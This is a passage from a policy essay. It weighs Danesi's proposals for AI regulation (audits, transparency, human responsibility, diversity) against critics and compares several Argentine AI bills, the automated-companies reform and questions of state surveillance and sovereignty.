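Andrea Saffie, another Chilean lawyer, raised a separate concern about cost. She told Deslandes that extensive documentation, testing and incident-reporting duties could strain small firms and push innovation into the informal economy. The 2026 amendments weaken this objection by giving smaller companies simpler paperwork and lighter quality-management duties. A legislator who copies the original 2024 text would miss these changes. Chile's bill has its own measures for small firms and lets companies test new systems under supervision.

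Saffie also points out that the EU starts from harmonised law, whereas Latin American countries differ in their rules on personal data, consumers, cybersecurity and competition. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, in *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, find the regional debate fragmented because there is no common strategy. Patricia Silberman, a lawyer who works on the same bar association's regional forum, partly answers this by saying that the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules are already closer to the EU's than to those of the United States. That makes a European-style law easier to fit into each country's legal system, but the differences between countries remain.

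Mariano Peruzzoti, a partner at the law firm Allende & Brea, told the 2025 conference that Latin America lacks the large market that lets the EU impose strict rules, and that such rules could scare off investors. He would rather countries amend their existing laws, an option missing from Danesi's brief. His worry about investors applies more to local start-ups that sell only at home than to multinationals, which must follow the AI Act anyway if they sell in Europe.

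Danesi has not answered these critics directly. Her closest reply is that regulation brings legal certainty. The brief lists predictability and investment among the expected results, and she argues in her thesis that clear liability rules encourage innovation because companies know their liability in advance. That is a fair answer to Peruzzoti if the rules are clear, but the missing standards show that clarity is difficult to achieve even in Europe. It doesn't answer Sepulveda, although Danesi acknowledges the shortage of specialists in her chapter for SELA. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer on the same forum as Silberman, defends his country's bill more concretely, arguing that it combines help for small firms with stronger duties for high-risk uses.

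Sepulveda would select risk tiers, human rights protections and transparency, and scale them to local conditions. This approach is compatible with treating the AI Act as a guide, and it suggests an order for adopting the Act's parts. A small authority could soon enforce a duty to tell applicants that a program ranked them. Checking whether a supplier had examined its data properly would take statisticians, lawyers and access to the system, so a country short of specialists might sensibly introduce that requirement for suppliers later, as the EU has had to do.

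## What would her approach mean for Argentina, and who should set the rules?

As of December 2026, Argentina has no general law on AI, and neither chamber of its Congress seems to have passed a bill to create one. The government's main text, the Recommendations for Trustworthy AI, advises public bodies on their AI projects. The cabinet office issued it in June 2023 as Disposición 2/2023. Its central idea is that an algorithm may carry out a task, but a person must make the decision and answer for it. This is close to Danesi's demand for human responsibility. But the recommendations aren't legally binding, and they don't cover private employers.

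Argentina's data protection law, Law 25.326, dates from 2000 and is binding. Its Article 20 bars courts and public authorities from judging a person's conduct solely by a computer-generated profile, and makes any such decision void. Argentina has therefore had a narrow version of Danesi's third commitment since then. However, the word "solely" leaves room for an official to approve a decision after a glance at the score, and the article doesn't apply to companies. A woman rejected by the supermarket's hiring program could ask for the data the chain holds about her, and could sue if she suspected discrimination, but she would still not learn how the program treated women in general.

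### Many bills, and a government that wants few rules

The Cámara de Diputados' *Citación a Reunión* (2024) called the lower house's science committee to a meeting on 6 August 2024 to hear experts on the AI bills. The speakers agreed that AI needed legal limits, according to El Cronista's *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso*, and the committee had eighteen proposals from across the parties. Glasserman Apicella (2025) counted at least nine proposals in *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?*, a review for the observatory DataGénero.

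In *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*, a study from Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025) found 43 bills under consideration. They compared how each bill would regulate AI, which conditions for developing AI it addresses, and which effects of AI it covers. They wanted to identify Congress's priorities, preferred approaches and neglected topics. The three counts may differ partly because they are based on different definitions of an AI bill. A bill against fake sexual images and a bill for a national regulator can both count as AI bills.

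Most such bills expire. In Argentina, a bill lapses if neither chamber passes it by the end of the parliamentary year after the one in which it was filed, and parliamentary years end in February. Granero (2024) showed deputies a table that listed a 2018 bill for a federal robotics council as lapsed. Legislators can file the same text again. This seems to have happened with *Marco regulatoria de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), since a later bill in the Cámara de Diputados has the same title and first article.

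President Javier Milei's government prefers to attract investment with light regulation. El Cronista's *Milei busca convertir a Argentina en un polo de IA* reports that he aims to make the country the world's fourth AI centre, with minimal rules to attract large technology companies put off by European law. His adviser Demian Reidel told the *Financial Times* that the policy was meant to favour American firms.

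The government's most ambitious proposal is a bill to replace the companies act of 1972, which it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would allow "automated companies", which algorithms or robots run without people, and decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules operate as software on a shared digital ledger. Current law does not provide for a company without people behind it, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections to the bill about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

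Other critics were blunter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari publicly challenged Milei's argument for the idea, according to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026). Culshaw (2026) reports in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* that technology analysts called the bill a leap into the void.

Legal personality itself is not worrying, because companies already have it and it gives an injured person a defendant to sue. But if an automated delivery company owns one self-driving van and almost nothing else, a pedestrian hit by the van could win in court and collect nothing. Poorly funded companies with human directors cause the same problem today, though a court can at least hold a careless director personally liable. By Danesi's standard of human responsibility, an acceptable law would have to name a person who answers for the company's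 significant decisions, even if compulsory insurance paid the pedestrian.

The bill was still pending in late September. Congress is holding extraordinary sessions from 1 to 31 December on eleven initiatives. They include the 2027 budget, a new incentive scheme for large investments and a trade agreement with the United States, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*.

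### Three bills and four commitments

Danesi does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 guidance or on any specific Argentine bill, although she may have done so in an interview or newspaper column. The survey of Latin American regulation in her 2022 book predates all of these texts. The comparison here applies her four commitments to them and is not her own assessment.

Three bills from the lower house show the range:

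- 0805-D-2024, Maximiliano Ferraro's *Responsabilidad algorítmica y promoción de la robótica, algoritmos verdes e inteligencia artificial*, relies mostly on encouragement. Unless a chamber passed it, it lapsed at the end of February 2026.
- 2130-D-2025, *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA*, follows the European model of risk levels. It will lapse at the end of February 2027 unless a chamber passes it first.
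- Marcela Pagano's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana*, from 2026, combines European-style duties with a large programme of public investment. It can remain pending until February 2028.

| Danesi's commitment | 2023 guidance | 0805-D-2024 | 2130-D-2025 | "Sovereign" AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits of high-risk systems | No duty | None; certification is compulsory only for the national public sector (Art. 9) | A new agency audits systems (Art. 25f); operators keep records for audits after suspected harm (Art. 5h) | Yearly and independent for public bodies (Art. 32e); periodic for high-risk systems (Art. 36g) |
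| Public transparency | No duty | Public register of risky systems (Art. 8) | Public register (Art. 18); notice before use (Art. 6) | Registers of government and high-risk systems (Arts. 32a, 35) |
| Human responsibility | Advice only | A general principle (Art. 4b) | Human review on request (Art. 11); a human decides where harm may be irreversible (Art. 12) | No fully automated final decisions with significant impact in public bodies (Art. 32h); human review for high-risk systems (Art. 36d) |
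| Diversity in design and oversight | No duty | Gender parity on the council (Art. 5) | Universities, firms and unions on the agency's board (Art. 27) | Mixed advisory council (Art. 11); public consultation (Art. 78) |

Ferraro's bill would be a law, but it would work much like soft law. Its authority would be an unpaid council of eight people that issues non-binding recommendations. The council could ask for an impact assessment before somebody introduces a system, but the bill sets no penalties, so the council would have no evident way to punish a refusal. The public register would include social scoring and emotion recognition at work, both of which the EU AI Act bans, but companies could continue these practices.

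The certificates are a bigger problem. Private companies could choose to apply for one, and Article 10 says certification should release a system's creators from later liability in court. If the supplier of the supermarket's program had a certificate, the women the program marked down might have no claim against the supplier, even if the program had changed since it was certified. A scholar who wants stronger liability for defective technology would have good reason to object.

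The 2025 bill is stronger on individual rights. Anyone affected by a system could demand a free explanation, and the operator would have fifteen days to send it, extendable once by another fifteen. In a dispute, the operator would have to prove that it had followed the law's principles. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems, which include hiring software and some self-driving vehicles, would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless.

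Employers would also find it difficult to avoid human review. Brazil's bill makes an exception where review would take disproportionate effort, but 2130-D-2025 makes one only where review is demonstrably impossible. The supermarket could hardly show that reviewing its rejected applications was impossible, especially since it would have to do so only for applicants who asked.

The bill's audit provisions are weaker. Operators must keep records so that auditors can investigate when somebody suspects or alleges harm, but a rejected applicant usually suspects nothing. The agency could audit on its own initiative, but the bill doesn't require it to examine every high-risk system. The bill also leaves the actual fines to later regulations.

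Pagano's bill comes closest to Danesi's position on audits. It defines an algorithmic audit as an independent evaluation of bias, impact, security and performance. Public bodies would need one every year, with technical and legal parts. Private companies with high-risk systems would face "periodic" audits, but the bill doesn't specify how often or who would choose or pay the auditor. Article 34 would give public bodies technical documentation and a testing interface for systems the state buys, but not the source code. That access would be enough to submit pairs of CVs to a hiring program and compare the scores.

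A company could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or a fixed maximum if that is higher, for verifiable systematic discrimination. Anyone who deliberately falsified a compulsory audit could go to prison for one to four years. This would probably discourage auditors from generating applicants' scores at random, as at least one did in New York.

But the drafting is careless. Article 13 refers readers to Article 32 for the list of banned uses, which is in Article 33. It also refers them to Article 36 for the duties of limited-risk systems, which are in Article 37. Article 36 contains the duties for high-risk systems, so on a literal reading an ordinary chatbot would need a conformity assessment and periodic audits. A court would probably correct the mistake, but such errors reduce legal certainty for companies, which is one of Danesi's reasons for supporting regulation.

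The timetable is also optimistic, given the EU's delays. The new agency would have to exist within 180 days, and private companies would have to comply fully within two years.

None of the three bills requires diverse teams to design AI systems. Their provisions on diversity mostly concern councils, boards and training courses. The 2025 bill goes slightly further by promoting consultation with workers before an employer introduces or changes software used to manage them. Consultation might reveal that promotion software penalizes career gaps, but it might miss the same problem in hiring software because the applicants most affected don't work there yet.

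### Two kinds of sovereignty

Regulatory sovereignty is a state's ability to choose and enforce its own rules for technology. Technological sovereignty is its ability to build or control the data, computing power and systems it depends on. A country can have one without the other. Suppose an Argentine regulator finds that an imported program ranks women too low in hospital queues. Regulatory sovereignty lets it order the hospitals to stop using the program, but if Argentina lacks technological sovereignty, the hospitals may have no replacement, which gives the supplier leverage in negotiations.

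Pagano's bill blurs the distinction. It defines technological sovereignty as the state's capacity to govern, control and decide on flows of data, computing, models and strategic knowledge. A state that regulates well could meet this definition without owning any computers. But the bill would also have the state build a public computing platform, a national data system and language models for the Spanish of the River Plate region. A fund would receive at least 0.15% of national spending each year. A later tax law could add a levy on companies that train commercial models on Argentine data.

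Danesi's concern is closer to regulatory sovereignty, though she presents the power of technology companies mainly as a challenge to democracy. In the SELA chapter, she warns about importing technology whose local effects a country cannot judge, which is a concern about the capacity to regulate. Her remedy relies heavily on states acting together, and her appearance at ParlAmericas in June 2023 fits that approach.

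The 2024 brief proposes three international measures: a conference to draft a treaty on disruptive technologies, a permanent dialogue with large technology companies, and a technology ambassador for the G20. Argentina belongs to the G20, so it could promote all three.

The treaty would most help a country of Argentina's size, because a company can more credibly threaten to leave one medium-sized market than twenty. In exchange, each state would give up some freedom to write its own rules, and the more reluctant members, including Argentina's current government, would probably limit how strict the treaty could be.

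A permanent dialogue with technology companies is easier to arrange but could work against Danesi's aims. Milei already met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta on a trip to the United States in May 2024, according to El Cronista's *El uso de la IA en el Estado*, and his government still wants minimal rules. Talks might help legislators understand the systems they regulate, but only if the states bring demands of their own.

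Denmark set a national precedent for a G20 ambassador in 2017, when it appointed an ambassador to deal with technology companies. Unlike the Danish ambassador, who can speak for a single government, a G20 ambassador would represent both the EU's members and the United States and could say little until they agreed.

### Build, regulate or stay out of the way?

Ariel Vercelli, a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, puts more weight on technological sovereignty. His survey of the country's AI policies and bills from 2018 to the end of 2023 is part of research that aims to strengthen that sovereignty. He sees AI systems and their regulation as shaping each other. On this view, a country that waits for foreign products before regulating gets involved only after others have chosen the data, the language and the purpose.

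Vercelli's approach covers a gap in Danesi's, because audits can be used to reject a bad system but not to build a better one. But developing systems locally would not by itself prevent bias. An Argentine company could train a hiring program in a public data centre on an Argentine supermarket's records, and the program could still learn to mark women down. Local ownership would make it easier to arrange access for auditors, but somebody would still have to require the audit.

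People who want lighter rules also appeal to sovereignty. Brey (2026), in *Regular la inteligencia artificial sin matar el futuro*, warns that Argentina will become more dependent on others if it legislates badly on AI. This worry is reasonable if the law requires paperwork that only multinationals can afford. It is a less persuasive argument for having no law, since a country without rules also depends on foreign companies' decisions.

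The government's argument about investment is strongest against rules that would fall directly on the investors it wants, such as the data levy and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in Pagano's bill. Danesi's audits mostly concern how companies and agencies use AI. A firm deciding where to build a data centre will probably care more about electricity, taxes and political stability than about whether a supermarket in Córdoba has to test its hiring software. Argentina could therefore adopt much of Danesi's programme and still compete for data centres.

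Argentina's trade relations with the EU and the United States limit how it can regulate AI. El Cronista argues that a lack of AI rules could obstruct Argentina's access to the trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. But the trade framework that Argentina and the United States announced in November 2025 included a promise not to discriminate against American digital services. Pagano's preference for national suppliers and her special duties for foreign companies might break that promise. An audit requirement that treated Argentine and American software alike would be much easier to defend.

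### When the state is the problem

Danesi, Vercelli and Pagano all give the state a large role in protecting people from technology companies. Sáenz Leandro argues that the region's governments act as intermediaries for these companies, which casts doubt on that role. A state that buys the companies' systems can extend both corporate power and surveillance, so greater sovereignty could leave a government freer to watch its citizens.

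In 2019, police in Buenos Aires held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the city's facial recognition system flagged him at a railway station. The software matched his face correctly, but the database of wanted people contained his identity number instead of that of another man with a similar name. An audit that tested only the face-matching software would have missed the error, which supports Danesi's case for also examining a system's data and effects. In July 2024, Milei's security ministry created a unit to use AI for tasks including monitoring social media and predicting crimes.

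The bills handle this risk unevenly. Ferraro's would let national agencies carry out mass surveillance if they obtained a special certificate. Bill 2130-D-2025 would limit continuous remote biometric identification for public security to certain cases, and only where a specific federal law and a judge permitted it. Pagano's would ban crime predictions based only on profiles or statistical correlations, but its Article 84 would let defence, security and intelligence agencies use AI when their missions strictly require it, under confidential supervision by Congress. Another draft in the Cámara de Diputados calls for independent audits and parliamentary control of all state projects that use AI and social analysis technologies.

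Danesi's commitments apply to public administration, so in principle they cover the police as well as the supermarket, but they will accomplish little if the government can choose a friendly supervisor. Under the 2025 bill, the executive would appoint the head of the agency's board. Pagano would fill two of the agency's five directorships through open competitions. The executive would choose one director, and each chamber of Congress would choose one by a two-thirds majority. This offers better protection against a compliant regulator, but it could leave seats empty. The national ombudsman also needs a two-thirds vote, and Congress left that post vacant for well over a decade.
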